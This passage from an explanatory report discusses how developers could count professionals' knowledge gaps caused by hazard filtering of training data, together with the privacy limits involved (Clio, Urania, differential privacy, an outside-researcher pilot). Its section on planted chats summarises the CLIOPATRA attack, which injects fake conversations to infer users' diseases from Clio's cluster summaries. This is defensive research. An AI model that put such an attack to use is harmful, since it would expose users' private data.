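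Restoring the knowledge would be a better test than removing it. A developer that used the switchable modules proposed by Roland and colleagues could turn the modules on for a randomly chosen half of its verified professionals, tell those users, and see whether they began to ask more than the other half. Random assignment would control for news events, seasonal changes and new product features, which affect both halves alike. The test would still not measure demand among people who had closed their accounts, and verified professionals may be more persistent than most.

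### Following users who leave

A developer can also compare what people do after good and bad answers. Suppose 200 professionals get a bad answer because of a gap in the model's knowledge, and 30% ask nothing more about toxicology in the next three months. Among similar professionals who got a good answer, 20% stop. The ten-point difference is 20 people, and if each used to ask two questions a month, the gaps suppressed or displaced about 40 questions a month.

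The comparison group is the main weakness, because people with unusual cases are more likely to hit a gap and may also be less likely to have another such case soon. The log doesn't record whether someone who left went to a competitor, returned to reference books or changed jobs. A short exit survey could help, though few people answer them. Colleagues who heard the complaints and never tried the model don't appear in either group.

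This method also requires a list of people who ask about poisons, which an aggregate study should avoid keeping. A professional who learned of the list would have another reason not to ask.

### Pooling several developers' counts

If several developers ran the same study, their combined logs might cover 80% of the profession's AI use instead of 40%. The analyst would then multiply the logged count by 1.25 instead of 2.5, so errors in the survey would matter less. The developers should each correct their counts for labeling errors before adding them up, because their labelers may differ in accuracy. If two companies had identical traffic, but one used a labeler with 99.5% specificity and the other used one with 99.4%, their uncorrected counts would be about 5,450 and 6,450 flagged chats per million.

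The overlap between the companies' users can help estimate how many people neither company sees. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. Suppose one developer finds 300 toxicologists among its users, another finds 200, and 60 people appear on both lists. The first developer's list includes 60 / 200, or 30%, of the second's. If it also includes 30% of all toxicologists who use AI for such questions, there are 300 / 0.3 = 1,000 of them.

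In their survey of earlier work on crash data, Rafe and Das name the two assumptions of this method that fail most often: that appearing in one list doesn't affect the chance of appearing in the other, and that everyone is equally likely to be found. A toxicologist who gets a bad answer from one chatbot may well try another, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If half of the 60 shared users were in both lists for that reason, an overlap of 30 would give an estimate of 2,000 instead of 1,000. People who are loyal to a single product make the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

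Pooling the two lists would still miss people who have given up on AI or who use only open-weight models on their own machines. The companies would also need a way to match users without showing each other who asks about nerve agents.

### When the range is too wide

Whether a range is narrow enough depends on the decision. Suppose a reference database for verified toxicologists would be worth its cost if it served at least 2,000 needs a month. A range of 3,125 to 5,000 is entirely above that threshold, so the developer should build the database even without an exact count. A range of 1,042 to 8,000 includes the threshold, so the developer can't decide from it, even by using the midpoint. That wider range would still be narrow enough for a remedy worth building at 500 needs a month.

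When the range includes the threshold, the developer should first find out which input widens it most. In the last row of the table, coverage contributes a factor of 2.4, retries a factor of 2 and suppression a factor of 1.6. A survey asking 200 members of a professional society which products they use could narrow the coverage estimate from 25–60% to about 33–47%, if the members who answered were typical and heavy users had the same habits as the rest. The range would then be about 1,330 to 6,000. Grouping chats by account could then reduce the uncertainty about retries. If that showed an average of 1.2 chats per need, the range would be about 2,200 to 5,000, entirely above the threshold.

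More labeling of the logs wouldn't have helped in this case, because the developer already knew the logged count. In practice, there is error both in the logged count and from missing users, and a team may be tempted to spend its whole budget on labels because the error in the logged count is easier to calculate. Reducing that error from 50% to 25% takes about four times as many random labels, or more than 120,000 in the earlier example. That would be a poor use of the budget while nobody knows whether the logs cover a quarter of the profession's use or more than half.

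## Privacy limits on counting small professional groups

A developer might be unable to publish even a perfect count of professionals' knowledge gaps, because some fields are so small that a narrow topic identifies the people who work on it. The World Health Organization authorizes only two laboratories to hold live smallpox virus. A published group of chats titled "Test stored samples of live smallpox virus" would point to their staff, even without a name or place in the title. If the group grew from 50 chats to 200 in a month, a hostile government could guess that one of the laboratories had started a new project. A count of gaps would also hint at what the laboratory's scientists had failed to find out.

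In its August 2026 appendix, Anthropic lists four outcomes that it treats as harms when it shares Clio results. Someone might link a named person to a conversation, learn a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, attribute a fact to a small recognizable group, or connect an organization with an activity it hasn't made public. In the smallpox example, the group and the organization could be harmed even if nobody found out who typed the chats. Anthropic sets no fixed minimum group size. It considers narrowing a cluster down to twenty real people much worse if they wanted advice on ending a relationship than if they like swimming. By that standard, twenty people who asked how a nerve agent works need strong protection too.

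### Clio's four layers

Tamkin and colleagues describe four layers of privacy protection in Clio. The model that summarizes each chat leaves out private information. Clio then discards clusters with too few accounts or too few chats. The model that describes each cluster also has instructions to leave out private information. Finally, another model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

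The team tested these layers in 2024 on 5,000 chats, using a model that rated text for privacy from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 means the text could single out a person or a small group, 2 means it could identify a specific organization or community, and 3 means it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people. Text rated 5 identifies nobody, and any rating of 3 or higher is acceptable. About 10% of the raw chats scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the chat summaries. Almost all the cluster summaries, which are what analysts see, scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

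This is a good result for ordinary topics, but 5,000 chats produce few clusters. If the clusters averaged 100 chats, the size Tamkin and colleagues assume in their cost estimate, the test covered only about 50 cluster summaries. Finding no failures in 50 summaries is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

The rating model also uses only the text it is given. It classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but the team had inserted fictional details, such as names and addresses, into the private ones. The smallpox title contains no such details. The model could recognize that the title identifies two laboratories only if it had information about how many laboratories do the work.

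A model that did know this would create a different problem. If the 600 professionals in the invented example were the whole field, an accurate description of them should fail the audit because it would narrow the possibilities to far fewer than a few thousand people. A vaguer description, such as "Explain how chemicals affect the body," would pass but would no longer show that the chats concerned dual-use knowledge.

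Anthropic applies all four layers only when it uses Clio for research. In safety investigations, it switches off the minimum sizes and the final audit, and staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes the same arrangement, with access limited to a small number of authorized staff. A toxicologist whose question looks dangerous could therefore be anonymous in a research run and traceable in a safety run. A developer that wants professionals to trust its count has to keep the two kinds of run separate, including any record of which accounts asked about toxins.

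### What a minimum size removes

Suppose toxicology has 30 subtopics with 40 chats each. A minimum of 50 chats per subtopic removes all of them, although together they hold 1,200 chats. A reader who knows the minimum can infer only that each subtopic has between 0 and 49 chats, so the total could be from 0 to 1,470. The developer can avoid this by asking one yes/no question of each chat, whether it is about toxicology, which would give the full count of 1,200. It could also merge the subtopics in threes to make ten groups of 120, but a group that combines snake venoms, pesticides and solvents would be little help in deciding which documents to put back into the training data.

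The minimum matters more with each label the study adds. The table divides the earlier example, with its 300 gaps, evenly among 30 subtopics.

| Count | Whole domain | Each subtopic |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 333 |
| Professionals' conversations | 3,000 | 100 |
| Professionals' conversations with a gap | 300 | 10 |

With a minimum of 50, the developer could publish how often professionals ask about each subtopic, but not how often the model fails to help them with each one. It could divide the 300 gaps into at most six groups. If the minimum for accounts were also 50 and the gaps affected 150 people, the developer could publish at most three groups.

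These figures assume the developer analyzes all of the month's 10 million conversations. A random sample of one million would contain only about 30 of the 300 gaps, so even the total would fall below the minimum. Anthropic also plans to raise its minimums substantially in future studies. With a minimum of 500, the total of 300 could not be reported even without sampling.

Setting a minimum count for publication doesn't always hide the counts below it. If a table reports a total of 300 gaps and the published groups add up to 270, the one missing group has 30. Anthropic acknowledges that readers can sometimes recover a suppressed count this way when a study sorts every conversation into fixed categories, but treats this as a harm only if it leads to one of the four outcomes on its list. In a small field it easily could, because the missing group may be one that only a single laboratory works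 on. The developer can prevent the subtraction by hiding a second group, but the table then loses more detail.

Comparing two months can also suggest who asked about a topic. Suppose a group has exactly 50 chats in March and is missing from the April table. Someone who knows that a particular toxicologist was on leave in April has reason to think this person asked about the topic in March.

### Adding noise

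Differential privacy limits this kind of inference by adding random noise to whatever the developer publishes. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two logs X and X′ that differ by one record, and for any set E of possible results,

Pr[M(X) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) ∈ E] + δ

The privacy budget, ε, limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. The other term, δ, is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails, often one in a million. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding one record can multiply the probability of a result by at most e^ε, or about 1.105. If the developer had a 20% chance of publishing a figure above 310 without the toxicologist's chat, the chance with it is at most 22.1%. A reader who sees the figure therefore learns almost nothing about whether the toxicologist asked.

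For a simple count, the usual method is to add a random number from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and equal tails on both sides. Its standard deviation is

√2 × c / ε

where c is the most that one protected record or person can add to the count. The table applies this to a true count of 300.

| ε | Most chats one person can add | Standard deviation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
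| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 297 to 303 |
| 1 | 20 | 28 | 240 to 360 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 14 | 270 to 330 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 283 | −299 to 899 |

Noise with a standard deviation of 14 is acceptable. If gaps occur independently at an average of 300 a month, chance alone makes the monthly count vary by about √300, or 17. The noise is also far smaller than the labeling errors described earlier. But a standard deviation of 283 makes the count useless because the noise is nearly as large as the average count itself.

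Differential privacy adds as much noise to small counts as to large ones. A standard deviation of 14 is negligible for the 10,000 conversations in the domain, but it exceeds the 10 gaps in an average subtopic. Differential privacy therefore limits detail much like a minimum size, but it makes small counts unreliable instead of removing them.

The developer gets the smaller noise only by counting at most one chat per person. If the 300 gaps come from 150 people, the capped count is 150, which is still worth publishing because it is the number of professionals affected. If they come from 30 heavy users, the count drops to 30, with a standard deviation of 14. Raising the cap keeps more of the gaps but increases the noise in proportion.

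Repeating the count uses more of the privacy budget. Twelve monthly counts at ε = 0.1 add up to 1.2 for someone who appears in all of them. To keep the year's total at 0.1, the developer would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 170 to each month's count. One annual count of people affected would need noise with a standard deviation of only about 14, but it wouldn't show whether a model released in June had made things worse.

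### Google's Urania, step by step

Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy difficult to apply to Clio because it produces rich written descriptions, and noise is easier to add to a number than to a sentence. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, solved this by having a model write each description from a list of keywords, without seeing any conversations. Their system, developed at Google, works as follows:

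1. A model summarizes each conversation, and software turns the summary into an embedding, as in Clio.
2. A private version of k-means chooses the cluster centers with some noise, and each conversation joins the nearest center.
3. The system adds noise to each cluster's size and skips the clusters that fall below a minimum.
4. A model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords for each one from a fixed list.
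5. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common keywords.
6. A model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone.

The total privacy budget is the sum of the budgets for the noisy steps. The last step adds nothing to it, because no calculation on a private result can weaken that result's guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't depend on how well a model removes names, whereas Clio's protection partly does.

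Two of the keyword lists that Liu and colleagues built from private chats had about 200 words each. A list of that length covering a million chats on every subject might include "poisoning" but probably not "acetylcholinesterase." A dual-use study could instead take its keywords from a public toxicology glossary, which would use none of the privacy budget.

The private clustering is harder to fix. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M with several privacy budgets. From the loosest setting to the strictest, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, and coverage of the topics found by a non-private version fell from 72% to 8%. Even the strictest setting was fairly loose. Its separate budgets, including those for cluster sizes and the keyword list, add up to about 5, and e⁵ is about 148.

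The first tightening removed 11% of the clusters but reduced topic coverage by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. Rare subjects are plausible candidates, since a few dozen chats have little influence on where a noisy cluster center lands. Readers might not notice the loss from the quality of the output, because an AI judge preferred the private descriptions to the ordinary ones 62% to 70% of the time.

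*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses no embeddings or private clustering. A model extracts keywords from each document, and the system adds noise to their counts and releases only the common ones. A model then proposes topics based on those keywords and assigns each document to one. With a tight privacy budget, the system finds fewer specific keywords and produces broader but still coherent topics. In tests at budgets of 0.1, 1 and 10, it described its clusters better than Urania did. The test data included banking queries, film reviews and news articles, but no chatbot logs.

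Broader topics are sensible but a drawback for a dual-use study. With five keywords per chat, a privacy budget of 0.1 and a δ of one in a million, a keyword would need to appear in several hundred chats to have an even chance of release. "Oxime," the drug class in the earlier example of an expert's question, might never be released. If no keyword is released, the model proposes topics from general knowledge. It might well propose toxicology anyway, and the system could then give a noisy count of the chats on that topic.

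That suggests a simpler approach of fixing the topics in advance and using the whole privacy budget to count them. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) describes such a system, which maps each text to a few concepts from a fixed list and publishes noisy totals. Because the concepts stay the same between analyses, a developer could compare the totals before and after a release, which is hard to do with clusters. Razeghi tested the system on consumer complaints and reviews, so its accuracy on conversations about toxins is unknown.

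### Protecting a conversation or a person

Differential privacy is defined for one record, and the developer decides what a record is. Urania and CALLIOPE both protect single conversations or documents. If a count has ε = 0.1 per conversation, someone with 20 conversations in it has a total ε of 20 × 0.1 = 2, so their data can change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to e², or about 7.4. For the virologist in an earlier example who asked 200 questions in a month, ε is 20 and the factor is about 485 million, so the guarantee gives that person no meaningful protection.

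Heavy users are also the easiest people to recognize in a small field, so a study of professionals should apply privacy protection to each person rather than to each conversation. Liu and colleagues leave this to future work, as do Cohen and colleagues. Razeghi explains that this is difficult for Urania because one person's chats can affect both the cluster centers and the contents of several clusters. The developer would therefore have to limit each person's influence at every step.

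With fixed topics, one limit on each user's total contribution is enough. Razeghi's system adds up a user's contributions and, if the total exceeds a set maximum, scales them all down in proportion. With a maximum of 20, each of the virologist's 200 chats would count as a tenth of a chat. The count would lose 180 chats, and at ε = 0.1 it would still include noise with a standard deviation of 283.

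Noise that hides each person's queries can still reveal the interests of the institute where they work. If 60 scientists at one institute each ask about the same rare virus, noise with a standard deviation of 14 won't hide the institute's interest in it. The developer could treat the institute as one record, but then c would be 60 and the standard deviation would be about 850. The developer would also need to know which accounts belong to which institute, and holding that list is itself a privacy risk.

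### A very small budget on a very large sample

In a Google study published in November 2026, Tucker-Ray and colleagues applied Urania to a far larger dataset of 2.1 million image conversations. They sorted the conversations into about 800 clusters, dropped any cluster with fewer than 50, and reported a total privacy budget of ε ≤ 0.04 with δ = 0. This is less than a hundredth of the budget in Urania's strictest published test, so strong privacy and useful detail seem compatible.

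The study's three-sentence privacy accounting gives the total budget, states that the protected unit is a single conversation, and mentions Poisson subsampling, which includes each conversation at random with a fixed probability. It doesn't divide the budget among the clustering, the keywords and the 21 yes/no questions. It doesn't explain why δ is zero, although Urania's published guarantee includes a δ for the clustering step.

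Subsampling is probably what makes the total so small. If each conversation has a probability r of inclusion, and nobody outside knows which ones the sample includes, a procedure with budget ε has an effective budget of

ln(1 + r × (e^ε − 1))

With ε = 1 and one conversation in 42, this is about 0.04. The alternative would be to add enough noise to meet a budget of 0.04 directly. Even if the whole budget were split equally among the 21 questions, each count would have a standard deviation of about 740. For an average cluster of about 2,600 conversations, that is an error of around 28 percentage points. The study ranks countries by tenths of a percentage point, so that much noise would make the rankings meaningless.

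This method is too imprecise for rare subjects. Sampling one conversation in 42 would leave about seven of the 300 gaps. Once the count was scaled back up, the combined error from sampling and noise would have a standard deviation of about 126. Using all the conversations and adding noise for ε = 0.04 directly would reduce the standard deviation to about 35, if each person contributed one chat. The developer should therefore count rare gaps across its full traffic and ask as few questions as possible, so that each gets a larger share of the privacy budget.

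Even with 2.1 million conversations, Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not precisely compare how people worded their prompts in different categories because of the noise. They also note that nobody can check the labels against individual conversations, and they regard their results as directional.

### When someone plants chats

All these calculations assume that the chats in the log are genuine. *CLIOPATRA* examines what happens when an attacker adds fake ones. The attacker is an outsider who knows a few facts about a target, can create accounts and submit chats, and reads the developer's published cluster summaries. The researchers used a local copy of Clio, not the live system. They mixed synthetic medical chats with real ones from WildChat, then tried to infer each synthetic patient's disease.

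In a copy of Clio running on the Qwen family of models, an attacker who knew only the patient's age, gender and one symptom exposed the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and nearly every disease the attack named was correct. With Anthropic's models, for which the company designed Clio's prompts, the rate was 17%. An attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded with 26% of targets when the copy analyzed 1,000 chats, 8% with 10,000, and 2% with 100,000.

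The decline suggests that an ordinary Clio run, which may cover hundreds of thousands of chats, exposes few people. But if the developer of a dual-use study screens all its traffic and clusters only the 10,000 chats about toxicology, the clustered set is much smaller. It is also certain to include any chat that passes the screen, whereas a random sample would probably leave that chat out. No one has tested the attack on a screened set, where the target's chat would have many similar neighbors, so the 8% isn't a forecast for this kind of study. It is still a good reason to publish numbers without written descriptions, because the attack relies on the text of the cluster summaries.

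Planted chats could also distort the numbers. If a group that opposes filtering posed as a toxicologist and submitted 300 questions, and the model failed on all of them, the count of gaps would double. Anthropic treats this as a threat to the research, not to privacy. Counting only one chat per account would make this harder, since the group would need 300 accounts.

The researchers reported the weakness to Anthropic before publishing. The company questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the overall risk, and described possible defenses, including better filtering of sensitive content and tighter access to Clio. Its August appendix says that planting chats is possible but would take effort "far out of proportion to the reward." Anthropic publishes the dates a study covered only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act or what question the study addressed. The planted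 chats would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a large enough cluster, and pass automated and human review.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside audit of the results from its pilot with three research groups. It gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London the cluster summaries it planned to publish, a description of the harms to look for, two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. The specialists could not identify any user or find any of the listed harms, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the project. Anthropic didn't count this as a violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but the finding led to the plan to raise the minimum sizes.

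*CLIOPATRA* responds that the audit doesn't rule out its attack. Once outside researchers help design studies, they or their acquaintances may know the question in advance and have a motive to plant chats. Privacy then depends on how hard it is to insert many conversations, and the paper cites reports that malicious actors already do this routinely. It argues that an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than the most practical one.

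The audit and the attack tested different things, so both results can be right. The Imperial College team worked from finished summaries, which fairly tests what a curious reader could learn, but not what someone who planted chats beforehand could learn. Anthropic's practical obstacles are real for a single study with an unannounced date. They would be weaker if the developer repeated a count of toxicology gaps every month with the same question, because anyone could predict when the next count would happen.

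Tracing a distinctive phrase to its source is also more worrying for a small profession than it was in the pilot, where the phrase led to an open-source project. Thousands of people may use the same software library, so identifying it reveals nothing about any of them. If the phrase came from a protocol for growing a rare virus, the same technique might lead to one institute.

### Which limit comes first

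None of the limits is severe for a single monthly total. A count of 300 gaps exceeds a minimum of 50, a count of the 150 people affected has a standard deviation of 14 at ε = 0.1, and the label "toxicology" identifies no one. The limits become a problem when a developer wants to know what to fix.

In toxicology, the minimum size will usually be the first obstacle. Poison centers, hospitals, regulators and chemical companies all employ toxicologists, so a subtopic such as pesticide poisoning doesn't identify a single employer. But the gaps are too few to divide among more than about six subtopics, or three if the minimum also applies to the number of people. Counting over a year instead of a month would help if the model stays the same.

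Security has more practitioners, so minimum sizes should cause less trouble. Suppose security staff encounter 3,000 gaps a month, spread evenly across 30 subtopics. Each subtopic would have 100, well above the minimum. But one analyst running AI agents can generate dozens of sessions. If the developer promises differential privacy for each person and lets each add up to 20 sessions, the noise will have a standard deviation of 283, enough to hide a count of 100 in every subtopic. Noise would then be a tighter limit than the minimum size, and the best way around it is to count the people affected instead of the sessions. With Clio, which adds no noise, the developer could publish all 30 subtopics, as long as none of them named a product that only a few companies use.

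Virology is the first field to reach the privacy limit on topic detail. A developer needs to know which viruses its model handles badly, because filtering can affect some families much more than others, as the study of protein models found for HIV and influenza. But the name of a virus may be enough to identify a laboratory, even when the group is large enough for its count to be published and the noise is small. Merging several viruses into one category would protect the laboratory but hide the differences the developer needs to see.

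In a field this small, a developer may be able to ask people for permission to publish counts. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, 82% of whom considered chatbot conversations sensitive. Each respondent judged 30 invented cases of data sharing. Informed consent, anonymization and the removal of personal details made sharing more acceptable. The recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect, even between a hospital and a technology company, or between research and advertising. The respondents were ordinary users, not virologists, but the result suggests that a developer shouldn't expect a worthwhile purpose to make up for a lack of permission. The developer could ask each laboratory for permission to publish a count for the virus it studies, and merge the counts of those that decline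 into a broader group. Both the laboratory and its individual scientists would have to agree, because one scientist's consent can reveal what their colleagues are working on.

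## Who can run such a study and publish its results

Only the developer holds a chatbot's full logs, so until 2026, outsiders who wanted to study how people use chatbots had to rely on developers' reports or public transcripts. On August 26, 2026, Anthropic announced that three outside groups had each used about 250,000 conversations with Claude to investigate their own questions, without seeing any of the text. Anthropic believes these are the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

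### How the pilot worked

The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Anthropic picked them because they had expertise it lacked, and because it already knew them and trusted them to cope with the rough edges of a pilot. Work started in February 2026, and Anthropic describes these steps in its appendix:

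1. The team submitted its research questions and a full set of facets and settings. Anthropic's staff helped put the questions into a form that Clio could run, and checked them for legal risk.
2. Anthropic ran the questions on WildChat, where the team could compare the labels with the transcripts. The team then had a last chance to revise.
3. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the final version.
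4. Anthropic ran it on a new sample of Claude conversations from April and May.
5. Staff read every cluster name and description before handing over the results, and redacted or removed some.
6. The team had about 60 days to analyze the results and share a first write-up, which Anthropic checked for accuracy.

Anthropic paid for all the runs and, where necessary, for the teams' own work on WildChat. The Stanford team also had a seed grant from a Stanford institute.

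The contracts let Anthropic object on grounds of user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. It had no other say in the findings, and the teams could publish results that were inconvenient for the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections to the teams' descriptions of how Clio works.

Anthropic also decided which results to share with the team. It redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended clusters in each study, not counting the Oxford facet it dropped entirely. It gave the team a reason each time. It shared most descriptions of misuse but withheld those that showed how users got around safeguards.

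The withheld clusters covered 3% to 4.3% of conversations, at least 30 times the 0.1% share assumed for toxicology. Shao and colleagues, the Stanford team, write that Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies, and that their statistics describe what remained. If some toxicologists' questions looked like violations, Anthropic could have removed them before anyone counted them. A dual-use team should ask for its yes/no totals to be calculated before any conversations are removed.

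### What the teams found

Shao and colleagues found that 56% of conversations with a task whose stakes they could assess were consequential or high-stakes, meaning that mistakes would affect other people, be hard to undo or do serious damage. In 72% of conversations, the user led and Claude assisted. Friction, which they define as anything that slows a user's progress, appeared in 49.7% of conversations.

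The breakdown of friction is the closest the pilot comes to measuring g. The labeler attributed 28.5% of the friction cases to the model's limited capabilities and 8.3% to hallucination (false statements presented as fact), or about 14% and 4% of all conversations. But a capability limit can be unrelated to missing knowledge, as when the model couldn't open a web link, and the hallucination figure includes only false statements that the labeler recognized.

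In the Oxford team's early results on how people feel while using Claude, users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed and to be more positive when it was warm. These correlations don't show which side influenced the other. A dual-use study might be able to use pushback to find refusals, but not errors that users didn't notice.

METR used conversations from Claude Code to estimate how much time coding agents save. It had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, then compared that estimate with the time actually spent. Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. Early results suggest that newer models save more time. METR's sample covered the weeks before and after a model release. A study of filtering could use the same design if the new model's training data differed mainly in what the developer had removed.

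Anthropic has released the aggregate results of all three studies, which total 2,077 rows according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. These results are unlikely to include a count for toxicology. The Stanford results group the conversations into 185 clusters of user requests, averaging about 1,350 conversations each, while a subject with 0.1% of traffic would have only 250.

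### What was hard

Anthropic found the pilot slow and resource-intensive. Its own researchers reword their questions many times over several weeks, but outside teams couldn't do this with Claude data because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They had to use WildChat to finalize their wording instead. A team studying dual-use knowledge would also need the purpose-written test conversations recommended earlier, because WildChat has few examples of specialists' work.

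Speed matters for a study of filtering because models change quickly. The pilot took about six months from the first partnerships to the announcement. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September, so a study of that length could report gaps in a model that many users had already stopped using.

The program doesn't appear to have expanded since. In early December, Anthropic's page still described the Oxford and METR write-ups as unfinished and invited interested researchers to fill in a form. The company says it hasn't yet determined how many studies it can support at once, or what kinds.

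### Questions a dual-use team could submit

The table gives draft questions for a study of toxicology, virology and security. No team is known to have submitted questions like these, so the last column is inferred from the pilot's published rules.

| Facet | Draft question and answers | Would the rules allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | Does the user ask how a toxic substance harms the body, or how to detect or treat exposure? (yes, no) | Yes |
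| Virology | Does the user ask how viruses infect cells, replicate or change, or how laboratories detect or study them? (yes, no) | Yes |
| Security | Does the user ask how a security flaw or cyberattack works, or how to find, fix or detect one? (yes, no) | Yes |
| Expertise | Judging only by what the user wrote before the first answer, how well do they know the subject? (beginner, student, practitioner, specialist, can't tell) | Yes |
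| Purpose | What does the user state or clearly imply that the answer is for? (work, study, fiction, personal interest, harm, no evidence) | Yes |
| Outcome | What happened to the user's main question? (no problem found, model said it lacked the knowledge, model gave a false answer, model couldn't open a file or link, model declined, can't tell) | Yes, but with unknown accuracy |
| Workaround | How did the user get an answer after a refusal? (open-ended) | Only in general terms |
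| Exact subject | Which virus, poison or software product is the question about? (open-ended) | Not where the answer points to one laboratory or company |
| Employer | Which organization does the user work for? (open-ended) | No |
| Return | Did the user ask about the subject again within three months? (yes, no) | No, because the pilot did not follow users over time |

The outcome question adapts the Stanford study's question about the root cause of any friction. The new version separates missing knowledge from unreadable files and refusals. It also includes a "no problem found" option so that Claude doesn't have to name a fault in every conversation.

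The rule on workarounds would hide some legitimate behavior. If a toxicologist is refused, adds "I work at a poison center" and then gets an answer, a labeler might count that as getting around a safeguard. The Stanford results include a general category of users who apply pressure to get past refusals, so a yes/no count of people who reworded a refused question would probably pass review, but a description of the wording that worked would not.

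The team also has to plan for the format of the results. The Stanford team received tables that crossed two facets at a time, but calculating g requires the subject, the user's purpose and the outcome together. A new study can solve this by making the subject question a screener, a yes/no question that determines whether Clio applies the other questions to a conversation. Shao and colleagues used screeners for friction and for high-stakes tasks. If the screener keeps only conversations about toxicology, a table of purpose against outcome gives the gap rate among professionals.

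The pilot's sample would still be too small. With the invented shares used throughout, 250,000 conversations would include about 250 on toxicology, 75 of them from professionals, and seven or eight with a gap. If the minimum group size were 50, Clio would report the first two figures and suppress the third. The team could estimate p and q this way, but it would need about 1.7 million conversations to expect 50 gaps.

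### Professionals outside the sample

The pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, so it would miss many of the professionals that the published usage studies also miss. METR's sample was even narrower, because it included only Claude Code users who let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Analysts who handle clients' code have good reason not to allow this.

Anthropic can analyze at least some of this traffic. Its January 2026 Economic Index report covers API use, and Anthropic says API traffic shows a wider range of agent use than Claude Code does. Confidentiality is a more likely obstacle for outsiders. Anthropic cites the exclusion as one reason the published clusters are unlikely to expose a company's private tools. A hospital or security firm could still agree to let a study include its account, and a dual-use team should recruit such customers before submitting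 its proposal.

### Other routes to the data

Employers can study their own staff's conversations without a developer's help. For *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a METR researcher analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff had generated in one month. A group of poison centers could do something similar. It would know each user's profession, and its toxicologists could check the answers for errors.

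This would give a good estimate of how often answers fail at those centers, but without an unfiltered model for comparison, it couldn't show how many of those failures filtering caused. It would also miss any use outside the employer's systems, a limit that *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) acknowledges in its study of one company's coding logs. Staff may also ask less if they know their employer reads the questions.

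Donated conversations can cover several products. *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* (Guo) describes the AI Observatory, a public platform that analyzes real AI conversations. A professional society could ask its members to donate every chat on a subject over some period, and experts could grade the answers. But donors are self-selected, and confidentiality would stop many members from sharing real cases.

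Developers' own reports have the largest samples and can use methods the pilot did not offer, such as the daily sampling and linked user survey in Anthropic's June report. But outsiders can't check the results. Anka Reuel, who co-leads the AI Observatory, told Guo that "there is no independent source to corroborate" what companies choose to release.

Government institutes that test models for dangerous abilities could do the most sensitive part of the work, which is comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one. Their experts could see a detailed list of gaps that the developer wouldn't publish. Professionals may not want a government to know who asks about poisons, so instead of sharing users' conversations, the developer could send questions that experts had written from cluster descriptions. This test would estimate the gap rate, but the developer would still have to count the questions.

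### A legal right to data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets some researchers demand data from the largest platforms and search engines without an invitation from the company. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes ChatGPT as the first generative AI service to come under the law's strictest rules, which will apply to it from January 2027.

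The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). It is unsettled whether the law also covers ordinary chat. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) see a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service.

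Article 40 contains two relevant rights of access to data. The first covers data that anyone can see on the service's interface, which is of little use for studying private conversations. The second lets vetted researchers request further data to study systemic risks, or to judge whether the company's measures against those risks are adequate. Vermeulen and Lemoine list public health and public security among the relevant risks. A team could plausibly argue that false answers to poison centers threaten public health, or that hazard filtering is a safety measure whose side effects need study, but a regulator would have to accept the argument.

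Even a successful request might yield data only on the product's web search. Because search can fill knowledge gaps, researchers with only that data would probably underestimate the gap rate for the product as a whole. The designation also gives them no access to Claude's logs.

### Reasons to withhold the results

A developer that has the count may have good reasons, such as commercial secrecy, not to publish all of it. Competitors could use the number of toxicology conversations to judge how well a product sells to hospitals, and they could use details of the filter to copy it. But the most useful figure, g, is a rate. A developer could report, for example, that about 10% of professionals' toxicology questions hit a gap without revealing its sales or how the filter works. The rate might persuade a hospital to buy a different product, but a hospital that relies on the answers has a strong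 claim to know it.

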